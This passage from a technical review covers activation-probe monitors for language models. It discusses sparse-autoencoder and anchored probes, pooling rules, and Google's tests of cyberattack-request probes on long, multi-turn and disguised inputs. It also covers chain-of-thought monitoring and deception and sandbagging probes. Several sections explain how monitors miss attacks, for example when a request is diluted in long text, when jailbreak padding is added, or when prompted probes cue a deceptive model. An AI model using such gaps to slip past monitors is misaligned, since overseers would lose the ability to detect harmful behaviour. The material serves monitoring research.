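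Monitors can still work on a model with a low value. Poulis and colleagues' probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. A model can lack the signal about token-level loss and still represent whether a simple statement is true.

Carmichael also tested transfer by applying probes trained on Wikipedia text to three question-answering datasets. The probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of cases. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors.

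A monitor that flags cases at random might do as well. If it flags 20% of cases, it catches 20% of the errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches 35% of errors, as it did for GPT-2 on ordinary text, the random monitor catches another $0.20\times 0.65=13\%$ of all errors. Carmichael did not calculate this baseline for the question-answering datasets, so the result is weak evidence of transfer. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROCs were only 0.499 to 0.568.

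### Why sparse autoencoder features were expected to transfer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. An encoder turns $h$ into a list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

Here $f$ is a function that sets most values to zero. Training chooses the weights to minimise

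$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Some versions drop the second term and fix the number of active features instead.

It was reasonable to expect these features to transfer, because an SAE learns them from ordinary text without labels, so the quirks of a small labelled dataset can't shape them. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property wherever that property appears.

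Researchers still use labels, however, when they choose which SAE features to monitor. In the previous section's example, an ideal SAE would have one feature for the general signal and another for the surface cue. A search for the best single feature on the source data would choose the cue, because it separates the classes better there, but on target A the cue does even worse than the raw probe. Separating the features therefore helps only if researchers use something besides source accuracy to choose between them. A person could inspect the features and reject the cue, which is part of the appeal of SAE-based monitors, such as one for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

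In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for single SAE features in the model Gemma 2 that show whether a question has an answer. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features and 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on raw activations.

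The ranking of the features and the raw probe varied across other datasets. A few features matched the raw probe on IDK, a set of SQuAD-style questions. Several features and the raw probe did well on equations, where a problem is unanswerable if it contains an undefined variable. Some features also did well on questions about celebrities' ages, where the raw probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

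Raw probes were no more consistent than monitors built from features. Their accuracy outside SQuAD varied widely, even though probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in similar directions. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made many results considerably worse for both kinds of monitor, although the task was nominally the same. When Heindrich and colleagues combined several features in one monitor, accuracy rose on SQuAD but did not exceed that of the best single feature on other datasets.

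When they searched each dataset separately, they found good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities in a layer where the SQuAD search had missed them. They conclude that the standard search is at fault, since good features exist. But a feature that works on one dataset may not represent answerability. The answerable celebrity questions name famous people such as Gerard Butler, while the others name unknown people, so a feature for famous names would be enough to tell them apart. Finding a good feature for each dataset therefore doesn't show that a single feature could work on all of them.

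### Absorbed features and lost information

A second problem arises while the SAE is being trained. Suppose that activations contain a direction $u$ for harmful requests and a direction $v$ for bomb-making, both of length 1 and at right angles. A request about bombs has both, so its activation is $u+v$. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

- two features, each with a value of 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$
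- one feature pointing along $(u+v)/\sqrt2$, with a value of $\sqrt2$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a request about bombs with two features, one for harmful requests and one for bombs, or with a single bomb feature that also encodes harmfulness. Both options rebuild the activation exactly, but training penalises active features, so it favours the single feature. This is called feature absorption. The feature for harmful requests then stays at zero when the request is about bombs, and a monitor that relies on it misses those requests.

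*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent absorption by breaking up properties that usually occur together. It randomly replaces 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "..." before computing the activations. On eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data, this raised the average AUROC of SAE probes by 1.48% on Pythia-160M and by 2.4% on Gemma-2-2B. Probes on raw activations still did better on both models.

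Absorption fell as well, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since masking changes much else about the training data. Another reason for the remaining gap is that these SAEs discard a lot of information, which a probe on their features then can't use. With 20 active features per token, the setting used in the transfer test, their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance in Pythia's activations and 53% in Gemma's. The SAEs were also small, with 4,096 features, so larger ones might come closer to raw activations.

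### SAE probes and prompted probes

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used a much larger SAE at OpenAI, with about 512,000 features, on activations from GPT-4o. They took each feature's highest value across all tokens in a text, then trained a linear probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes. With enough training data, these probes usually beat probes trained on raw activations when the test texts resembled the training texts.

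Tillman and Mossing ran four transfer tests. For both harassment and violence, they tested probes on a change from English to other languages and on a change between single messages and longer conversations. Among probes that performed equally well in the original domain, SAE probes did worse than raw probes in two of the four tests. An SAE probe that started with a higher score could still do better in the new domain. Tillman and Mossing note that three earlier studies also found poor transfer for SAE probes.

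The probes differed in the tokens they used as well as the type of feature, since the SAE probes used every token and the raw probes used only the last one. When Tillman and Mossing restricted the SAE probes to the last token, the probes lost much of their advantage on most tasks, so part of their benefit in the training domain came from pooling.

They also tested prompted probes, which add a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and read the activation at the end of the combined text. Prompted probes matched or beat raw probes in all four transfer tests. The model may work out the answer only when asked, as Wang and colleagues' models may have done with harmful requests. The question may also make the model carry the result to the last token, where the probe can read it.

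Prompted probes take more compute because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. The question also reveals what the monitor is meant to detect, and Tillman and Mossing warn that this could lead a deceptive model to hide unsafe outputs. An ordinary probe gives no such cue because it adds nothing to the text.

### Similarity to a fixed set of examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, much as Nyoma did to compare models. They first join a text's activations from all $L$ layers into one long vector:

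$$g(x)=\bigl(h_0(x),h_1(x),\dots,h_{L-1}(x)\bigr)$$

They do the same for every anchor $a_i$ and compute the angle between the two vectors:

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, and a linear probe learns from those lists. The anchors come from the training data and don't need labels.

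One task was to predict whether a model would answer a mathematics problem correctly, given the first 128 tokens of its solution. Another was to detect unsafe responses in two conversation datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The standard probe used raw activations from one layer, 80% of the way up the model. The table gives average AUROCs with the monitored model unchanged.

| Task | Test data | Standard probe | Anchored probe |
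|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Same dataset (MATH) | 0.779 | 0.818 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 |
| Safety | Same dataset | 0.926 | 0.912 |
| Safety | The other dataset | 0.783 | 0.779 |

The standard probe's performance fell by 0.149 when it moved from MATH to GSM8K, while the anchored probe's fell by 0.065. Anchored probes also transferred better between every pair of trivia datasets, by up to 0.131, but they did not help on the safety data. Bakker and Louizos found that Toxic-chat's real conversations lay further from the BeaverTails anchors than other BeaverTails examples did, so the anchors may have represented those conversations poorly.

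The two probes are more alike than they look. If the cosines between texts stay within a narrow range, arccos is close to a straight line over that range. A weighted sum of angles is then roughly a constant minus a weighted sum of cosines:

$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x)\approx c-\left(\sum_i k_i w_i\frac{g(a_i)}{\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)\cdot\frac{g(x)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert}$$

where $k_i$ is the steepness of that line for anchor $i$. This is a linear probe on activations scaled to length 1, and its direction has to be a combination of the anchors' activations. The restriction may keep the probe from using some narrow cues. But the anchors come from the source dataset, so any cue that varies among them remains available.

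The gain on GSM8K may also have little to do with anchors, because the anchored probe read every layer and the standard probe read only one. A linear probe on the full vector $g(x)$ would separate the effect of anchors from the effect of reading more layers.

### Moving a monitor to a different model

Anchors have a clearer advantage when the monitored model changes. The same coordinate can mean different things in different models. Standard probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models' activations have the same length. An anchored probe instead uses a list of angles to the same 300 texts, in the same order, for any model. To reuse the probe, an operator only has to run the anchor texts through the new model once, without labelling anything.

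For each target model, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that had transferred best among the other models. On MATH, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.780, about the same as standard probes trained on the target model. On the safety data, they averaged 0.864 for BeaverTails and 0.836 for Toxic-chat, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the target. When the dataset also changed, from MATH to GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.705, higher than the standard probe's 0.630 when only the dataset changed. The losses were larger at a threshold set for 10% false alarms, especially on the safety data.

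Some transfers failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, borrowed probes for mathematics had an AUROC of 0.524, while new probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. On Llama-3.2-3B, borrowed probes for TruthfulQA were near chance, while the model's own probe worked well. In both cases the activations contained the information, but it was related to the anchors in a different way from the one the probe had learned. Bakker and Louizos cannot yet predict such failures, so an operator would need labelled examples from the new model to discover them.

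## Combining scores over tokens, and Google's test on long inputs

A probe that scores every token produces 1,000 scores for a 1,000-token text and nearly a million for a large codebase. Researchers usually train probes on short texts, but an attacker can hide a request anywhere in a long one. The pooling rule that combines the scores can therefore determine whether a probe transfers, even if the probe's direction works equally well on every token.

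### Why length matters

Suppose a request for malware takes up 50 tokens, each with a score of 10, and every other token scores 0. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean score is 50 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.5. In a text of 900,000 tokens, it is about 0.0006. A threshold of 0.25 would catch the request in the short text but miss it in the long one.

Lowering the threshold would only partly help, because the scores of real tokens vary, which makes long attacks harder to rank above harmless texts of the same length. If each score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The attack raises the mean by $500/n$, which is $500/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, or 15.8 for the short text and 0.53 for the long one. The formula from the geometry section then gives an AUROC of almost 1 for the short length and about 0.65 for the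 long one.

The maximum avoids this dilution, since the highest score stays near 10 however much harmless material surrounds the attack. But the highest score produced by noise also tends to rise with the length of the text. The largest of $n$ independent noise values is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.2 for 900,000.

Even this slow growth greatly increases false alarms. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts exceed it. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens is like 900 of those texts, so the chance that at least one token exceeds the threshold is $1-0.99^{900}$, or more than 99.9%. Raising the threshold from about 4.3 to 5.6 would bring the false-alarm rate back to 1% and still catch the attack. So in this example the maximum is easier to fix than the mean, as long as the operator has long harmless texts for setting the threshold.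 In practice, false alarms should rise less steeply, because the tokens of a real text aren't independent.

### The main pooling rules

Let $s_j$ be the linear probe's score for token $j$. Mean pooling gives the text the score

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j$$

An exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent tokens. It starts at $m_0=0$ and updates at each token:

$$m_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$$

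The text's score is the highest value of $m_j$. With $\alpha=0.5$, each new token counts for half of the average, so the average mostly reflects the last few tokens.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight. In the version that Kramár and colleagues used, a small neural network first turns each activation into a shorter vector $y_j$. Each of $K$ "heads" then has a learned vector $q_k$ that sets the weights and another, $v_k$, that sets the scores:

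$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_j \exp(q_k^\top y_j)\,v_k^\top y_j}{\sum_j \exp(q_k^\top y_j)}$$

MultiMax replaces each weighted average with a maximum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_j\, v_k^\top y_j$$

Rolling means are a compromise between an average and a maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a rule that averages the scores in every window of $w$ consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

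$$\max_t\,\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}s_j$$

Kramár and colleagues combined this rule with attention, so that each window has a weighted average. For a single head, the score is

$$\max_t\,\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\exp(q^\top y_j)\,v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\exp(q^\top y_j)}$$

They used ten heads and windows of ten tokens.

To apply each rule to the malware example, we assume that the 50 attack tokens are consecutive and that the attention rule has one head, which gives each attack token $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of a neutral one. The attack scores below leave out noise. The noise columns give the standard deviation for the first two rules and the approximate highest value for the others.

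| Pooling rule | Attack, 1,000 tokens | Attack, 900,000 tokens | Noise, 1,000 tokens | Noise, 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Attention | 8.9 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Rolling mean, w = 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

Attention helps a great deal in the short text, where the attack tokens get 89% of the weight. In the long text, which has 900,000 neutral tokens, they get less than 1%. To get half of the weight there, each attack token would need about 18,000 times the weight of a neutral one, and training on short texts does little to produce such extreme weights. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) makes a similar argument about the vectors that search systems use to represent documents. Any weighted average of a text's parts, including one based on attention, dilutes the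 content of each part.

In this example, attention still ranks the long attack far above harmless text, because 0.08 is large compared with the noise. Attention fails only when the threshold was set on short texts, whereas mean pooling also loses the ranking.

Rolling means filter out isolated high scores. If one token in a window of ten scores 10 and the rest score 0, the maximum is 10 and the mean is only 1. But an attack whose suspicious tokens are spread thinly over the text would also get a low score.

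### Google's test on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose these requests partly because they are hard to detect. A request to exploit a security flaw can look much like a request to fix one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, and only 41 attacks were spread over several turns of conversation. To make long test inputs, the researchers combined requests with public code repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

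For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They chose both the probe and its threshold without any long validation inputs, so the test measures how a monitor tuned on short inputs performs on long ones. The table also includes multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious later, and disguised attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

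| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe with MultiMax at test time | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 3.94% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
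| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence that pooling matters. The researchers trained both linear probes with mean pooling and switched the second to a moving average only at test time. On short attacks, the two probes missed similar shares, 13.69% and 11.37%. On long attacks, only the mean probe failed. The second probe's direction evidently still worked on the attack's tokens, and averaging over the whole input had hidden their scores.

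The same substitution in the attention probe increased false alarms even more. Using MultiMax at test time reduced missed long attacks from 87.88% to zero, but raised the share of long harmless prompts flagged from zero to 43.97%. The number of heads probably matters too, since each one adds its own maximum to the score. Among probes trained with MultiMax from the start, one with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, while the standard version flagged 7.76%. However, results for the hard-maximum probes varied widely between random starting points, so part of this difference may be chance.

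The rolling attention probe avoided both problems, and the researchers chose it for further experiments. Using MultiMax with it at test time reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 3.03% to 1.73%. The published percentages imply about 231 long attacks, so the difference is only three prompts.

The paper introduces MultiMax to fix attention probes that flag too many long inputs. But in its main results, these probes flag too few. They miss most long attacks and flag no long harmless prompts, as we would expect from the dilution example.

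### A lost ranking or a shifted threshold

All these error rates depend on thresholds set for short prompts, so they don't measure how well each probe ranks long ones. The inequality used earlier for harmful requests bounds the AUROC between long attacks and long harmless prompts. The AUROC must be at least about 0.96 for the rolling attention probe, but it could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1 for the ordinary attention probe and from 0.56 to 1 for the version that uses MultiMax at test time.

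The last two probes may therefore rank long inputs well and only need different thresholds. An operator could check this by running them on long harmless traffic and resetting the threshold, which would require far fewer resources than training on long inputs. The rolling probe has the advantage of working with a threshold chosen on short prompts, which matters because one monitor has to handle prompts of every length.

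Training on long inputs also solved the problem for the attention probe, so its formula can represent a rule that works at both lengths. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. Activations for a million tokens take up so much memory that the full training set didn't fit on the accelerator chips, so the researchers had to build a system to load it in pieces.

They also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at rules similar to MultiMax. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. The design's weights came from short training data, but AlphaEvolve had used results on some long inputs to choose between designs, so the design's success on long inputs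 is weaker evidence of transfer than the rolling attention probe's.

### What better pooling did not fix

No design was best on every kind of attack. The rolling attention probe missed about 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of disguised ones. On the disguised attacks, it did about as well as the ordinary attention probe and only slightly better than the mean probe. Training on long inputs helped little with either kind of attack.

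The probes that caught most of these attacks also raised many false alarms. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling attention probe flagged 11% of them. There were only about 61 harmless conversations, but this difference is too large to be explained by the sample size.

Dilution also seems to matter in shorter prompts. The researchers applied known jailbreaks, such as adding a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply, to short attacks. The mean probe missed 70.48% of the resulting prompts, while the linear probe with a moving average missed 2.95%. If the jailbreaks surround a request with other text, they lower the prompt's mean score without necessarily changing the scores of the request's own tokens.

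A disguise may instead lower the scores of the tokens themselves, as when a story replaces the suspicious wording, and a pooling rule can only combine the scores it receives. If the malice of a conversation lies in how its turns fit together, there may be no short passage with high scores for a rolling mean to detect. These explanations fit the results, but testing them would require the scores of individual tokens.

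### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A language model that reads the prompt can catch some attacks that a probe misses, but the probes cost over 10,000 times less to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade, in which the probe's score $s$ determines what happens next:

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{allow the prompt} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\
\text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\
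\text{flag the prompt} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

To choose the two thresholds, they start with a system that sends every validation prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe, starting with those it scores highest and lowest and working inward. At each step, they move prompts from whichever end adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

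The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had lower error than either monitor alone. The researchers also report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

In new domains, a cascade's weakness is that the probe's score determines which cases count as uncertain. If an unfamiliar attack scores below $\tau_1$, it isn't sent to the language model, so the cascade can correct only mistakes where the probe's score is uncertain. The mean probe's near-total failure on long attacks shows that a change in length can cause many confident mistakes.

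This work informed the monitors now running in Gemini, but every method in the test let through some known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Reading a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which creates another pooling problem. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used activations from the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful. The paper tested seven models with four ways of preparing the training data.

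| Pooling | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.925 |
| Mean | 0.913 |
| Last token only | 0.720 |

The table comes from a corrected version of the paper. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Chrabąszcz and colleagues had reported that mean pooling and last-token reading both performed almost at random, while max pooling reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. Mean pooling's poor result was due to a rounding error. The mean-pooled probe subtracts one number in the thousands from another, and its decision depends on a difference of about 1. The evaluation used a low-precision format in which neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 to 16 apart, so rounding erased the difference. With more precise arithmetic, mean pooling did almost as well as max pooling.

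The remaining gap of about 0.01 is weak evidence about pooling, because the max-pooled probes are also neural networks with tens of millions of parameters, while the mean-pooled ones use a simpler statistical classifier. The comparison between the mean and the last token is fairer, since both use the same type of classifier. The last token did worse in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its score also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result depended heavily on which token the probe read.

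Good pooling did not guarantee transfer to new data. On two Gemma models, max-pooled probes trained on the WildGuardMix safety dataset had AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.817 on its test set, but they scored only 0.307 and 0.462 on Aegis, another safety dataset. Probes on the other five models scored between 0.720 and 0.875 on Aegis.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues recovered much of this loss by using the whole sequence of scores. They computed the probe's score after each token and gave a second classifier features of the resulting curve, such as its average, slope and final value. With the probe and the second classifier both trained on WildGuardMix, the AUROCs on Aegis rose to 0.802 and 0.835 for the two Gemma models. Pooling the scores into one number had evidently discarded useful information about how they changed over time.

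The gains were largest where the original probe was weak. Across all combinations of model, training set and test set where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. But for the five Llama and Qwen models, it did not help predict mathematical errors when the dataset changed between GSM8K and MATH. The shape of the curve can also depend on the dataset.

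### When pooling changes the result of a rewriting test

The pooling rule can also affect what researchers conclude from rewriting texts. In a 2026 forum experiment, a researcher trained probes on lies told in role-play and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The role-play answers were free dialogue, while the sandbagging answers were structured responses to multiple-choice questions. To see whether this difference made the probes transfer poorly, they replaced each sandbagging response with a sentence in a fixed format that stated only the chosen answer.

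The main test used 912 responses and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a separate probe for each pooling rule:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Standardising the format seems to help when the probe uses the whole response and to hurt when it uses only the last four tokens. A researcher who tried only one rule could reach either conclusion, depending on the rule. Results from other rewriting tests may likewise hold only for the tokens those probes used.

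The experiment doesn't show that format caused the reversed ranking, because the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, changed the length and moved the answer close to the end. Each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the two rows differ in probe direction as well as in the tokens averaged. None of the four AUROCs is high enough for a useful monitor.

### When pooling matters little

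Pooling matters much less when the texts are short and the test data resemble the training data. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs with Gemma 2 9B on public classification tasks, such as judging whether an action is ethical or whether a news story is about politics. The attention, rolling and MultiMax probes, along with AlphaEvolve's designs, had median AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.983. On Gemini's long inputs, the same kinds of design ranged from catching almost every attack to missing most of them.

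This is partly because a trained probe can adjust its weights to suit its pooling rule. If every training text has about 1,000 tokens and a typical attack raises the mean by 0.5, the fitting procedure chooses a direction and a constant for which a rise of 0.5 is enough to flag the attack. The adjustment stops working when text length changes.

Pooling can also matter little when the signal is present in most of the tokens, as it might be if a model keeps up a deceptive persona for a whole reply. The mean then stays the same however long the text is, and it may be a better choice than the maximum because averaging over many tokens cancels noise. If every token in a 1,000-token text scores 0.5 higher than it otherwise would, the mean rises by 0.5, which is about 16 times its standard deviation. The maximum also rises by 0.5, but that is only about 1.4 times its standard deviation of 0.35.

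Pooling can also matter less when the task is easy. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used probes to recognise environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. Reading the last token worked best for environmental topics, the easiest of the three, while max pooling worked best for the other two. The paper suggests that the last token may already summarise an easy sentence well enough, whereas max pooling picks up a few strong signals in harder ones.

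Even among short texts, the choice of which tokens to average can matter. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that the markers separating conversation turns made up 53% of the tokens in one probe's training examples. The markers were the same in both classes and diluted the signal, so Bajwa and Poesio left them out. They also compared last-token, mean and attention pooling for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in one model, and the best pooling method depended on the behaviour and the data.

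No pooling rule can recover a signal from tokens that don't contain it. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), linear probes detected almost no sign of spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt. Probes on response tokens mostly worked better. The exact choice of response tokens may matter little once a probe reads a suitable part of the response. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, for example, this choice explained only 0.6% of the variation in performance between deception probes.

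## Varying the training data

A better pooling rule can't fix a probe whose direction is wrong for the new domain, but training on more varied data might. If a surface cue correlates with the label in one dataset but not in another, a probe trained on both should rely on it less. Researchers have tried this with factual errors, lies, risky conversations and attacks on AI agents. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from whether the training data included the test domain.

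### From one dataset to forty-one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large-scale test in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Using Llama-2-7B-chat, they first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. The eight test datasets came from three other kinds: short factual questions, summaries, and choosing how a passage continues. Each example was a prompt with a supplied answer labeled correct or incorrect. The probes therefore learned to detect false statements, which has generally transferred better than detecting a model's own mistakes.

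The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test datasets as the training data become more similar to them. The last column is for a simpler probe that uses the difference between the class averages.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Also other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
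| Also the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

With logistic regression, the TruthfulQA probe was about 25 points less accurate than a probe whose training data included the test dataset. Training on 41 datasets from other tasks closed about 60% of that gap. Adding similar datasets raised accuracy by only 2 more points, while adding the test dataset itself raised it by 8.

Part of that last gain may come from the probe recognising GPT-4's writing style. On XSum, a set of news summaries, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 90.2% when the training data included XSum. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, so the probe could have learned to recognise its style. The same cue may have inflated transfer, because GPT-4 also wrote false answers for many of the training datasets. It can't explain all of the transfer, since the 41-dataset probe was 71% accurate on Story Cloze, where the wrong endings come from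 the dataset itself rather than from GPT-4.

The number of tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Accuracy tended to rise as Liu and colleagues added tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if the probe's main problem is that it relies on cues specific to a dataset, because more examples from the same dataset contain the same cues.

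### Leaving the target out or putting it in

Two later studies seem to conflict on whether such diversity helps. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their seven tasks and tested it on the seventh. Whichever task they left out, the probe did much worse than one trained on that task. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, and it did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind.

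Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of the training data, while Ying and colleagues included the target data and tested on new examples from the same datasets. When Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven tasks, it performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. So the two studies largely agree when they use the same design.

Extending the earlier example of a general feature and a surface cue shows how much the design matters. Suppose there are $k$ training tasks. The general feature separates the two classes by 1 in every task. Each task also has its own cue, which separates the classes by 3 there and is pure noise everywhere else. With equal amounts of data from each task, Fisher's discriminant gives the general feature a weight of $k$ and each cue a weight of 3. The formula for AUROC then gives

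$$\text{new task: }\;\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{2(k+9)}}\right),\qquad \text{training task: }\;\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k+9}{2k}}\right)$$

| Number of training tasks | AUROC on a new task | AUROC on a training task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.987 |
| 6 | 0.673 | 0.868 |
| 41 | 0.739 | 0.783 |
| Unlimited | 0.760 | 0.760 |

As the number of training tasks grows, the probe puts less weight on any one cue relative to the general feature, and transfer improves. But six tasks are too few to overcome cues this strong, so the six-task probe would perform well on a training task and poorly on a new one.

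A probe can succeed on its training tasks without a general feature. If we delete the general feature from the example, the six-task probe still has an AUROC of 0.807 on each training task, because it adds up six unrelated cues. On a new task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Ying and colleagues' joint probe shows that a single direction works in all of their domains, but that direction might be a sum of narrower ones. They suggest this as a possible explanation for why the general direction didn't help the model answer correctly. The transfer between their five kinds of truth is better evidence that the domains share something, because they tested those probes on kinds of truth left out of the training data. They recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still evade the detector.

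### Can other tasks' probes supply the missing direction?

Azizian and colleagues also asked whether the six other probes contained the right direction in some combination. They restricted the new probe to a weighted sum of the old ones:

$$\theta_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\,\theta_i$$

They then chose the six weights $\alpha_i$ using labelled examples from the target task. The probe still did worse than an ordinary probe trained on the target, even though it had more help than an operator could give it in a new domain. They conclude that the target's direction lies outside the span of the other six directions.

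This shows that the best probe for the target uses something the other six lack, but the tasks may still share something. In the example with six training tasks, the best combination of their probes has an AUROC of 0.673 on a new task, while the general feature alone would give 0.760. Each of the six probes contains the general feature mixed with its own cue, and any combination that cancels all the cues also cancels the general feature.

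Adding up the seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. Azizian and colleagues also take this as evidence that the directions are nearly at right angles, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. This argument is weaker, because directions that overlap with the same sign reinforce each other. In the example, the sum of the separate probes has exactly the same direction as the jointly trained probe, however strong the general feature they share.

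Azizian and colleagues trained a more flexible classifier, made of 16 small neural networks and a gate that decided which of them should handle each activation. On a task absent from training, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when the researchers tuned its settings on that task. The gate could only choose among rules the networks had learned from other tasks.

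### Which part of the training data has to vary

A large and varied dataset may still hold constant what changes in the new domain. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* measures this for deception probes by varying several parts of the training setup separately.

Each probe learns from a pair of instructions. In the default pair, one instruction tells the model to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world", and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. After each instruction, the researchers insert the same short statement as the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", instead of having the model write one. The probe learns to use the activations on the reply to predict which instruction preceded it. The standard setup leaves out the reply's last five tokens, so the remaining text usually doesn't show whether the statement is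 true.

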